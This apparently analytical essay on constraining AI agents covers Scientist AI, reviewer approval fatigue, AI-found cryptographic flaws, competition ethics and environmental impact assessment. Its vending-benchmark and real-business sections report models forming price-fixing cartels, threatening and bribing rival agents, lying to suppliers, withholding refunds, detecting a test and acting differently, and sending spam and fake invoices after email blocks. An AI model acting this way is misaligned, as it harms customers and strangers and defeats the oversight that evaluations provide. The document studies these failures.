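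People would still run the experiments. Suppose malaria persists in a village where every family has a net. Either the mosquitoes resist the insecticide or families aren't using the nets, and the two explanations seem equally likely. Exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide would provide one bit of information if it showed which explanation was right. Counting the cases again would provide none if both explanations predict the same number. Scientist AI would suggest the mosquito test, a person would carry it out, and the result would help the system revise its theories.

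Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the answers still affect the world through the people who use them. An election forecast, for example, can influence the election. They suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, as with the counterfactual oracle, and using a second copy of the system to check whether showing people the answer could cause harm. They also warn that asking for action plans could bring back the dangers of an agent. This is a serious limitation for large requests, because an authority that wants to end malaria will usually want a plan.

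The proposal also has trouble with very unlikely conditions. A conditional probability is the chance that the condition and the outcome both happen, divided by the chance of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. A system with hidden aims could then pick whichever answer served those aims. Bengio and colleagues would reject questions whose condition is impossible or has a probability below some small threshold, especially if harm could result. A question that assumed a very unlikely cure might therefore get no answer.

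Scientist AI could also check the actions of other agents. It would estimate the chance that an action breaks any plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that chance were too high. But someone still has to write the rule and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How well people check what an AI proposes

Leaving the decision to people protects the district only if they reject bad advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Much of the research it reviews concerns agents that repeatedly ask for permission. Users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept automated suggestions, even wrong ones, and they agree more often if they see the suggestion before forming their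 own view.

Expertise doesn't fully prevent this. In one cited study, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare occasions when they have to step in. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, developers treat approval as a sign of success, and training produces plans that are even easier to skim.

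Their paper is an argument based on other researchers' studies, and it doesn't estimate how often reviewers let a harmful action through. The evidence also applies to some designs more than others. An authority that has to approve 300 small steps in a campaign is in much the same position as the tired users. Approval fatigue is unlikely when an authority has a year to examine one drug recipe, though it may still trust the AI too much.

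One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. Another reply is that better tools and explanations will help. They partly agree, and suggest several changes:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
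- The agent presents related actions together, so that reviewers can judge them as a group.
- Reviewers regularly do the work without AI to maintain their expertise.
- Nobody who benefits from an approval is responsible for giving it.

However, explanations can themselves be wrong or increase unjustified trust, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

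Organisations can also test their reviewers by planting known errors. Suppose the authority plants 20 errors in an agent's proposals, and a reviewer catches 14 and misses 30%. If a second reviewer also misses 30%, independently of the first, the two together would miss 9%. But if both reviewers trust anything that reads well, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second will help much less.

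### Weaknesses in cryptography

Checking a message for errors, even perfectly, doesn't help if the message is dangerous because it is correct. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and the company published both.

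*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) reported more sensitive findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, a change that had been several years away.

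US agencies also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their own move. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had also asked AI companies to pause this work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings "rattled markets".

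All of this happened while the methods were still secret. If an AI sent such a method through an exempt channel, any harm that readers did with it would not add to the AI's penalty. A person would still have to take the decisive step, but that person could be anyone who obtained the text. For example, a careful health authority might refuse to release the self-spreading organism, but someone else could steal the instructions and release it. The authority therefore has to judge the message carefully and also control who can read it.

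Withholding such research entirely also has a downside. The two companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### A drug designed with AI

Drug development puts several human decisions between an AI's finding and its use. Rentosertib is a possible treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), said in July that AI had identified the drug's biological target and helped produce the molecule.

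People then tested the drug in stages. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* described parallel trials in China and, after approval from the US drug regulator, the United States. Both compared the drug with a placebo over 12 weeks to study its safety and get early evidence of whether it worked. In the Phase 2a results Insilico reported, patients taking 60 mg a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out.

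Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, the trial will involve 320 people at 47 centres in China. It will compare how fast lung capacity declines over 52 weeks in patients taking the drug and patients taking a placebo.

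At each stage, people can decide whether to continue by looking at what happened to the patients. They don't have to follow the AI's reasoning or trust its explanation, which makes a trial a much stronger check than an approval button. A trial can still miss rare harms. If 160 people take a drug that seriously harms one person in 1,000, there is an 85% chance that none of them will be harmed.

A health authority could test an AI-designed malaria drug in the same way, because a drug given to 160 people mainly affects those 160. The authority couldn't test the self-spreading organism on such a small scale.

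## When the requested outcome is a loss for someone else

Ending malaria would cost some people money, such as those who sell malaria drugs, but their loss isn't necessary for the campaign to succeed. Other requests succeed only if somebody loses. A company that wins a market takes customers from its rivals, a plaintiff who wins damages takes money from the defendant, and when one candidate wins an election or one bidder wins a contract, the others lose.

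The two simplest ways of treating an intended effect both fail when that effect is a loss for someone else. Exempting the effect from the penalty also exempts the harm, however the agent brings it about, while penalizing all harm to others prevents the agent from competing at all.

### Thirty customers

Suppose a new company asks an agent to win customers from a rival that sells bed nets. The rival has 100 customers who each buy one net for $10, and each net costs the rival $6 to make. The new company can make the same net for $5. The agent could cut the company's price to $8, and 30 customers would switch. Or it could keep the price at $10 and jam the rival's ordering system, so that 30 customers' orders fail and they buy from the company instead. Assume the jamming damages nothing else.

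| | Cheaper nets | Jammed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | +$90 | +$150 |
| The 30 customers | +$60 | $0 |
| Rival's profit | −$120 | −$120 |
| Total | +$30 | +$30 |

The rival loses $4 on each of 30 nets under both plans. The totals are also equal, because both plans replace nets that cost $6 to make with nets that cost $5.

If the designer exempts the rival's loss, for example by putting it on a permitted-effects list, cutting the price of nets scores 90 and jamming the orders scores 150 at every λ. If the designer penalizes every loss, the scores are 90 − 120λ and 150 − 120λ. The agent then jams the orders when λ is below 1.25, does nothing when λ is higher, and never cuts the price.

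### Which losses a competitor may cause

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he denied that this principle forbids competition. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thought that people in general do better if everyone can pursue such aims undeterred, and he concluded that the losers have no right to protection from this kind of suffering. In the last chapter, *Applications*, he wrote that society should interfere only when the winner used means that the general interest forbids, namely fraud, treachery or force.

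Mill's rule permits the price cut and forbids the jamming. It is less helpful when the means fit none of his three words. For example, an agent that bought up all the netting in the country would leave the rival with nothing to sell, without deceiving or forcing anyone. Mill also thought that bad social institutions create many of these conflicts, so an agent can follow the rules of a contest that people would do better to abolish.

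In *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, a group of shipowners wanted to keep the tea trade from certain Chinese ports to themselves. According to StudyBuddy Pro's summary, they offered rates so low that the Mogul company could not profitably send its ships there. They also gave a 5% rebate to shippers and agents who dealt only with them, and anyone who dealt with a competitor lost the rebate for the whole year. The shipowners had no personal ill will towards Mogul. The House of Lords held in December 1891 that Mogul had no right to sue.

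In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen had argued that the law can't forbid every act that harms another trader, calling such a rule a "strange and impossible counsel of perfection" (quoted on Casebriefs). A penalty on all harm to others imposes much the same rule on an agent. Bowen distinguished people who combine their capital to compete from people who combine to harm someone. In Quinn v Leathem (1901), union officials had threatened a butcher's customer with a strike to stop him buying from the butcher. The House of Lords held the officials liable, stressing that they had conspired, made threats and carried them out (judgment on BAILII).

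The Mogul decision is a poor guide for a present-day agent because UK competition law now forbids the kind of cartel the court tolerated. Even in 1891, most of the judges thought the shipowners could not have enforced their agreement against one another. Ross (1996), in *The Evolving Tort of Conspiracy to Restrain Trade Under Canadian Common Law*, reported that Canadian courts had never rejected the decision, so victims of such agreements cannot sue for conspiracy unless they can show malice. A malice test is especially weak for agents, because an agent pursuing only profit can ruin a rival without any ill will.

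Economists distinguish pecuniary externalities, which are losses that reach people only through prices, from other external harms, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. The usual reason for ignoring losses through prices is that somebody else gains the same amount. If the rival kept all 100 customers by cutting its own price to $8, it would lose $200 and the customers would save $200. Smoke damage has no matching gain. On this test, the price cut is acceptable and the jamming isn't, because the jamming interferes directly with the rival's business.

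The argument for ignoring losses that come only through prices assumes competitive markets, so it doesn't excuse a cartel, which also harms its customers only through prices. Even in competitive markets, Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986, price changes can make people worse off overall when information is imperfect or some kinds of insurance don't exist. Adding up gains and losses in dollars also counts every dollar equally, although a worker who loses a job may suffer more than 30 customers gain by saving $2 each. And distinguishing price effects from other harms is little help in an election, where votes have no price.

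The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, forbids harm as an aim or a means but can permit it as a foreseen side effect if the good is important enough. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and another bombs a weapons factory knowing that as many civilians nearby will die. The doctrine forbids the first bombing but may permit the second.

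A designer could turn this into a test by asking whether a plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. If the rival replaced its 30 lost customers the next day, the company would still have sold 30 cheaper nets, so the rival's loss is not a means to the sales. But the jamming works only if the rival can't take orders.

The result depends on how we describe the harm. If only the rival's lost profit counts as harm, the jamming passes too, because the company keeps its sales even if the rival later finds new customers. Philippa Foot raised this difficulty in 1967 with the case of cave explorers whose exit is blocked by a fat man stuck in it. They could blow him up and say that they wanted only to break him into small pieces, not to kill him. But a strict reading of the doctrine would forbid requests for help with winning an election or a lawsuit, because a candidate can't win unless the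 opponents lose, and a plaintiff who asks for $1 million in damages intends the defendant to lose $1 million.

Consent works better for elections. Someone who runs for office or bids for a contract accepts the risk of losing under the rules, so an agent may beat them within those rules, but not by forging votes or bids. However, a defendant usually hasn't agreed to the lawsuit, and the rival's factory workers never entered a contest with the new company.

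A better test may be whether the people who decide the contest do so freely and with accurate information. They could be customers in a market, a court in a lawsuit, voters in an election, or a buyer awarding a contract. A designer could permit any loss that follows from a decision that meets this test. The price cut meets it, but the jamming doesn't, because 30 customers tried to buy from the rival and failed. Bribing the buyer or lying to the voters would fail too. But the shippers in the Mogul case freely accepted low rates and rebates, so the test wouldn't rule out a plan to drive out a rival and then raise prices.

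### Measuring harm to other people

To include harm to others in an impact penalty, the designer needs a way to quantify it. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari and colleagues add other people's expected future rewards to the agent's own. The designer chooses how much weight others receive, and agents in the paper's gridworlds ranged from self-centred to selfless as this weight changed.

Let λ be the weight on other people's gains and losses. Cutting the price of nets then scores 90 − 60λ, because the customers' savings offset half of the rival's loss, and jamming the orders scores 150 − 120λ. The agent jams the orders when λ is below 1, cuts the price when λ is between 1 and 1.5, and does nothing when λ is above 1.5. It therefore competes fairly only if it values a dollar of other people's money somewhat more than a dollar of its principal's. Most real sabotage also does some damage, which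 widens the range of λ over which the agent competes fairly. If the rival had to spend $60 on repairs, jamming would score 150 − 180λ, and the agent would cut the price for any λ between 0.5 and 1.5.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider penalizing only reductions in what others can expect. The scores are then again 90 − 120λ and 150 − 120λ, so the agent never cuts the price. Counting only losses worked well for the malaria plans, where the nets did far less damage than the organism, but the two plans for winning customers cause equal losses and differ only in what the customers gain.

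Another of their versions measures which actions others can still take. After the price cut, every customer can still order from the rival, but after the jamming, 30 can't. A measure that included "order from the rival" would therefore penalize only the jamming. The designer would have to leave out "keep all 100 customers", because both plans prevent the rival from doing that. In effect, the designer has to decide which abilities people are entitled to keep.

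**Harm compared with a default action.** Richens and colleagues define harm more precisely in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They ask how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action, given everything that actually happened:

harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U is how well the person does. The agent maximises its expected utility minus λ times the expected harm. A medical example shows why the comparison has to be made person by person. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if they go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the people it kills would have lived without it, so the second treatment harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody.

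If the default is doing nothing, each plan costs the rival $120, so the definition doesn't help with the bed nets. If the designer instead chooses fair competition as the default, meaning the price cut, then the price cut causes no harm. But jamming the rival's orders doesn't harm the rival either, because it would have lost the same 30 customers under the default. Jamming harms only those customers, who each pay $2 more than they would have under the default. Jamming therefore scores 150 − 60λ and the price cut scores 90. The agent cuts the price whenever λ is above 1, but only because jamming harms the customers.

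In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern count an action as harming someone only if it causes a worse outcome than an alternative would have, and that outcome also falls below a default utility, which depends on the situation. For example, a diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than a tip would have, but whether this is harm depends on whether waiters in that country can normally expect one.

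The rival's profit falls from $400 to $280 under both plans. Both plans harm the rival if its default is $400, and neither does if its default is $280 or less. To distinguish the plans, the designer must describe the outcome in more detail and set a default under which a firm can expect its ordering system to work but can't expect its customers to stay. The definition then gives the right answer only because the designer has written the rules of fair competition into the default.

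Richens and colleagues note that this default varies from case to case, whereas their own definition requires only the difference between two outcomes. That is an advantage in medicine, where a death is bad however it comes about. In competition, the designer seems to need a default that varies, because the same loss is acceptable in one case and not in the other.

### What agents do when told to win

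Business simulations show how language models behave when their instructions mention winning but include little about how to do it. In the earliest, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. The main problem was competence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and it rarely recovered.

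The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent is instructed to maximise profits and its bank balance, and is told it will be "judged solely" on its final balance. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

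As models improved at the task, their misconduct became more deliberate. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water. When another machine ran out of Kit Kats, Claude raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. It also promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar but kept the money.

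These actions harm different people. Raising the price of a scarce chocolate bar is usually legal, and Mill would probably have allowed it. The refused refund harms a customer who isn't competing with anyone. The agreement on water also harms customers, but it helps the rival. If the two net companies agreed to charge $12, the rival would earn $200 more from its 100 customers, so a penalty that covered only harm to rivals would penalise the price cut but not the cartel.

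Two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. In May 2026, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, had dropped the other misconduct, and earned less. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, attributes these changes to Anthropic's removal of training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Since that training affected both skill and honesty, the result doesn't show how much honesty reduces earnings.

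The improvement didn't last. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could control the competitor's prices. Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in July, first objected that price fixing is illegal but later tried it, using threats and bribes when GPT-5.6 Sol refused to join. Novak reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

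Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes an episode from the same tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the one to break the agreement. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to sell them for at least $2.15. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Breaking the agreement was the only part of the scheme that benefited customers, who paid a cent less than the agreed minimum. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it to the simulated head office, because it considered Sol's behaviour competitive and not fraudulent. This is close to Mill's distinction, though Opus overlooked the original agreement.

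In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three newer models with earlier ones. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made up the number.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
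| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

The most successful model never lied, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to win this contest. Another model, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. A model that has learned to avoid one unfair method can still use another, which is a reason to list each forbidden method.

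Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised a simulation of running a vending machine for a year and remembered details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. It could behave better or worse in a real market than it did here.

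Models also misbehave when the money is real. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, the models sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it began sending strangers invoices, totaling $12,431, for work it had never done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. None of these people were the models' competitors, so an exemption for losses to rivals would not have excused the harm.

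Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, has agents compete by running businesses they invent. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes rules that set a goal and also limit the agents' methods. Agents may not contact strangers to make sales, must make refunds easy and must deliver within 24 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and made no sales, so it took no customers from anyone.

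## Environmental impact assessment as a model for authorising change

A new dam can supply a city with water and flood the farms upstream. Before approving such a project, nearly every country now requires some form of environmental impact assessment, a study of what the project would change. The United States introduced the requirement in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, and the European Community followed in 1985. The procedure is a useful comparison for conservative agents because it deals with large changes that somebody has requested.

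### From application to decision

In 1978, a company applied to the US Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The case later reached the Supreme Court, whose opinion, published by FindLaw, describes the environmental impact assessment in detail.

Officials first screen an application to see whether it needs a full study. Some rules set a fixed threshold. In the UK, for example, any commercial plan to extract more than 500 tonnes of oil a day needs a full study. NEPA requires a full environmental impact statement for a "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment, and the ski permit qualified. Most actions don't qualify. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office reported an official estimate that about 95% of reviews covered types of action that agencies had already judged to have no significant effect,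 while fewer than 1% led to a full statement.

Officials then state the project's purpose and set the scope, meaning the effects they will study. The Forest Service included effects outside the forest, because a resort would bring shops and houses to the valley below. It compared five levels of development, from no action to 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers. It predicted that within ten years 31 species on the mountain would decline and 24 would increase.

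The study predicted that even if the permit were refused, private building would bring enough wood smoke and traffic to push the valley's air quality below state standards unless local government acted.

The Forest Service expected the valley's deer herd to shrink by about 15%. During public comment, the state's game department, which put the herd at more than 30,000 animals, warned that the loss could exceed 50%. The final statement reported both forecasts. It also listed ways to reduce the harm (mitigation), such as closing roads in the fawning season and limiting wood stoves. Many of these depended on the county government, which the Forest Service did not control.

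In 1984, the regional forester approved the second-largest option, with 16 lifts for 8,200 skiers. The company still needed approval for a detailed plan before it could build. Once a project is running, officials should monitor it to see whether the predictions were right.

Each step corresponds to a choice that the designer or principal of a conservative agent has to make.

| Step | Question about the project | Choice for the malaria agent |
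|---|---|---|
| Screening | Does it need a full study? | Which actions the agent may take without asking |
| Scope | Which effects will the study cover? | What the deviation measure counts |
| Purpose | What is the project for? | The intended effect and the task reward |
| Alternatives | What else would work, and what if nobody builds? | The rival plans and the inaction baseline |
| Effects | What would each option change? | The agent's predictions |
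| Mitigation | How could the builder reduce the harm? | Changes to the plan, including desirable offsetting |
| Public comment | What have the assessors missed? | Who besides the principal may object |
| Decision | Is the project worth its effects? | Penalty strength or a cap, and who sets it |
| Monitoring | Were the predictions right? | Inspections and places to stop |

The way a project's purpose is defined can decide the outcome before anyone studies the effects. In the 1990s, the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The US Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never considered using two smaller sources. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1997. A health authority would make the same mistake if it asked its agent to "end malaria with a single release", because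 that wording rules out every option except releasing the organism.

### Study without a required result

Opponents of the ski resort sued. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to work out its mitigation measures before issuing the permit, and had to analyse the worst case for the deer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) unanimously reversed that ruling. NEPA prescribes a procedure and leaves the result open, so it prevents uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones. After a proper study, the justices wrote, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd. (In the end, nobody built it.)

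This arrangement separates measuring an effect from counting it against the plan, whereas an impact penalty does both at once. An assessment can include population growth without treating it as a reason to refuse. An assessor could report all 55 units of change from nets and medicine and all 110 from the organism, broken down by kind. The health authority could then choose the nets without anyone having to set λ or write a list of permitted effects. It could also reject cure and cancel, because the report would show the agent pushing deaths back up.

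The procedure therefore works only as well as the person who decides. An official who doesn't care about deer can read the forecast and approve the resort. Other laws, such as those on endangered species, give some protection, and so does publicity. Justice Sotomayor has argued that the required statement makes an agency publicly accountable for the harms it decides to tolerate. The agent can't take over the official's role, because voters can't remove it and courts can't question its reasons.

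The dispute over worst cases also matters for agents. In 1986, the White House council that oversaw NEPA replaced its requirement for worst-case analysis with a requirement that agencies consider unlikely catastrophes when credible scientific evidence supported them. If the organism had a 1% chance of spreading across a continent, a report that gave only the expected change would omit the fact most likely to alter the authority's decision.

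### The oil well and the railway

Assessors also have to decide how far to follow a project's consequences. The highest courts of the UK and the United States gave opposite answers in cases about oil decided within a year of each other.

The British case concerned six oil wells at Horse Hill in Surrey. The county council approved them after studying the greenhouse gases released at the site, about 140,000 tonnes over the life of the project. It did not count the nearly 10.6 million tonnes that burning the oil would release. A local resident, Sarah Finch, challenged the decision.

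In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the permission for oil wells was unlawful. Everyone agreed that people would inevitably burn the oil and that an established method could estimate the emissions. For the majority, that made the emissions an effect of the wells, even though they would occur elsewhere and after refining. The judges contrasted oil with steel, which may end up in cars, aircraft or many other things, so officials might reasonably conclude that nobody can estimate the resulting emissions.

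Lord Sales, who dissented, argued that national governments deal with such emissions through policy, and that a local council shouldn't take over that role. But all five judges agreed that councils couldn't each answer the question differently. The ruling doesn't stop a council from approving an oil well once it has assessed the emissions.

The American case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, describes an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still found the statement inadequate because the federal transport board had not properly studied the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The appeals court said that more oil production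 was the railway's "undisputed purpose".

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion rests on two points:

- Courts must defer substantially to an agency's judgement about what to study and in how much detail.
- An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, especially those that other people would start and that the agency has no power to regulate. Distant effects of the project itself can still count, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream.

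Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. The board had no legal power to refuse a railway over what its trains would carry, so it didn't need to study harms that couldn't affect its decision.

The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* finds this inconsistent with the Court's rules on who may sue. If the board had refused the railway, owners of oil rights could have sued over their losses, because judges would have traced those losses to the refusal. Yet the ruling treats the same chain of causes as too weak when it leads to environmental harm. It also lets an agency count the jobs that extra oil would bring to the basin but leave out the pollution from producing it. An agent that counted its task's consequences in this way would favour large projects.

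The two courts' tests would often give the same result for malaria. If the organism drifted into the next district, both would probably count that, since it resembles pollution from the project itself. But suppose a company has signed a contract to open a mine as soon as malaria ends. The mine is nearly certain and its pollution is predictable, so the reasoning in Finch suggests that the authority should assess it. Under Seven County, the authority may leave the mine out because it is somebody else's project. An agent that used the Seven County test to measure its own impact would have a reason to get other people to carry out the harmful parts of its plans.

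A practical argument for the American test is that whoever regulates the mine can review it separately. All eight justices relied on a version of this argument. Kranz and Perls reply that the later review may never happen, because Congress and the agencies are exempting more projects.

Courts in Europe have largely agreed with Finch. In September 2024, the High Court in London cancelled permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven, and in January 2025 a Scottish court found the approvals for the Rosebank and Jackdaw oil and gas fields unlawful. The EFTA Court, which interprets European rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, ruled in May 2025 that emissions from burning extracted oil and gas are effects of the project. That October, the European Court of Human Rights said that governments must at least estimate such emissions, including those released abroad, before they allow production.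 But it found that Norway had not violated anyone's rights by granting exploration licences, because Norway could make the estimate at a later stage.

### How assessments fail

When only projects above a certain size need an assessment, developers have a reason to split a large project into smaller ones that fall below the threshold. Ireland once required an assessment for peat extraction only when the site covered 50 hectares or more. In 1999, the European Court of Justice noted that no peat project there had ever been assessed, although mechanised digging was steadily destroying valuable bogs. It held that countries must not let developers escape the law by splitting projects.

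American courts ask whether each part has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building alone. Half a bridge fails this test, so its builder has to assess the whole bridge. But the test would not catch the eleven local strains of the organism that could pass a cap on the change from each step, because each release is useful by itself and the agent could seek approval for each one separately. Kranz and Perls add that the Seven County ruling may make it harder to distinguish separate projects from one project unlawfully divided, because courts now defer to agencies on which projects are separate.

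**Cumulative effects.** Suppose a river can lose 20% of its water before the fish die, and five farms each apply to take 6%. Each withdrawal would be harmless by itself, but together they would take 30%. Assessors often neglect such cumulative effects. When Lourdes Cooper and William Sheate examined 50 British environmental statements in 2002, only about half mentioned them. The White House council required US agencies to consider them from 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024, but its 2025 guidance tells agencies to avoid the concept. Kranz and Perls write that other federal laws do little to fill the gap, because most regulate one pollutant from one source at a time.

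A developer who can't avoid damage may be allowed to compensate for it elsewhere, for example by restoring a wetland to replace one under a new road. This legal version of offsetting often falls short. Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies worldwide and found that only about a third of the policies and individual offsets were reported to achieve no net loss of nature. In one Australian case, road builders put up more than 300 nest boxes to replace hollow trees felled for a highway, but the three threatened species they were meant for hardly used them.

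If a restoration method works one time in three, a builder who destroys 10 hectares must treat 30 to replace 10 on average. But if success depends on something all 30 hectares share, such as the local soil, there is still a two-in-three chance that the restoration fails on all of them.

Other offsets protect land that would supposedly have been lost anyway, so their value depends on the assumed rate of loss. Martine Maron and colleagues (2015) found that Australian policies assumed rates that were, on average, more than five times recent ones. Suppose a developer protects 100 hectares for ten years. If officials assume that 4% would otherwise be lost each year, the developer gets credit for saving about 34 hectares. If the true rate is 0.8%, the developer has saved only about 8. An agent that received credit for planned offsets could exploit the same error, so the authority should give credit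 only for observed repairs.

Ralf Buckley (1991) compared numerical predictions in Australian impact statements with actual outcomes and put their average accuracy at 44%. The predictions were less accurate when the damage turned out worse than forecast. This is discouraging for an agent whose penalty depends entirely on its own predictions, though a modern system might predict better.

**Delay.** The White House council reported in 2020 that US agencies took an average of 4.5 years (median 3.5) to complete an impact statement and issue a decision. Final statements averaged 661 pages. The federal transport board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. When the project is a cure, delay also harms the people who need it. But speeding up the procedure may not help much. Research cited by Kranz and Perls found that serious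 delays under NEPA are rare and often come from understaffed agencies and overlapping standards.

It is hard to tell whether assessments change decisions, because nobody can observe the same project without one. Final approvals are also a poor guide, since a developer who expects scrutiny may improve the design before applying. A Danish study of screening between 1999 and 2003 found environmental improvements, made before or during screening, in nearly half of the projects. Most of these improvements brought projects into line with existing standards. Assessment seems better at improving projects than at stopping them, which would suit a principal who wants the task done with less damage.

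### The US rules in late 2026

The United States has recently made its assessments faster and narrower. In 2023, Congress set a normal limit of two years and 150 pages for an impact statement, or 300 pages for an unusually complex project. In February 2025, the White House council withdrew its government-wide rules, leaving each agency to follow its own. The Department of the Interior then created an optional 28-day procedure for energy projects.

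The department used this procedure to approve the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana. Citing Seven County, it said it didn't have to study the emissions from burning the coal, because it had no control over the burning and the effects were too remote. A British council would now have to study emissions of this kind.

On 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026), the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It affects several of the steps:

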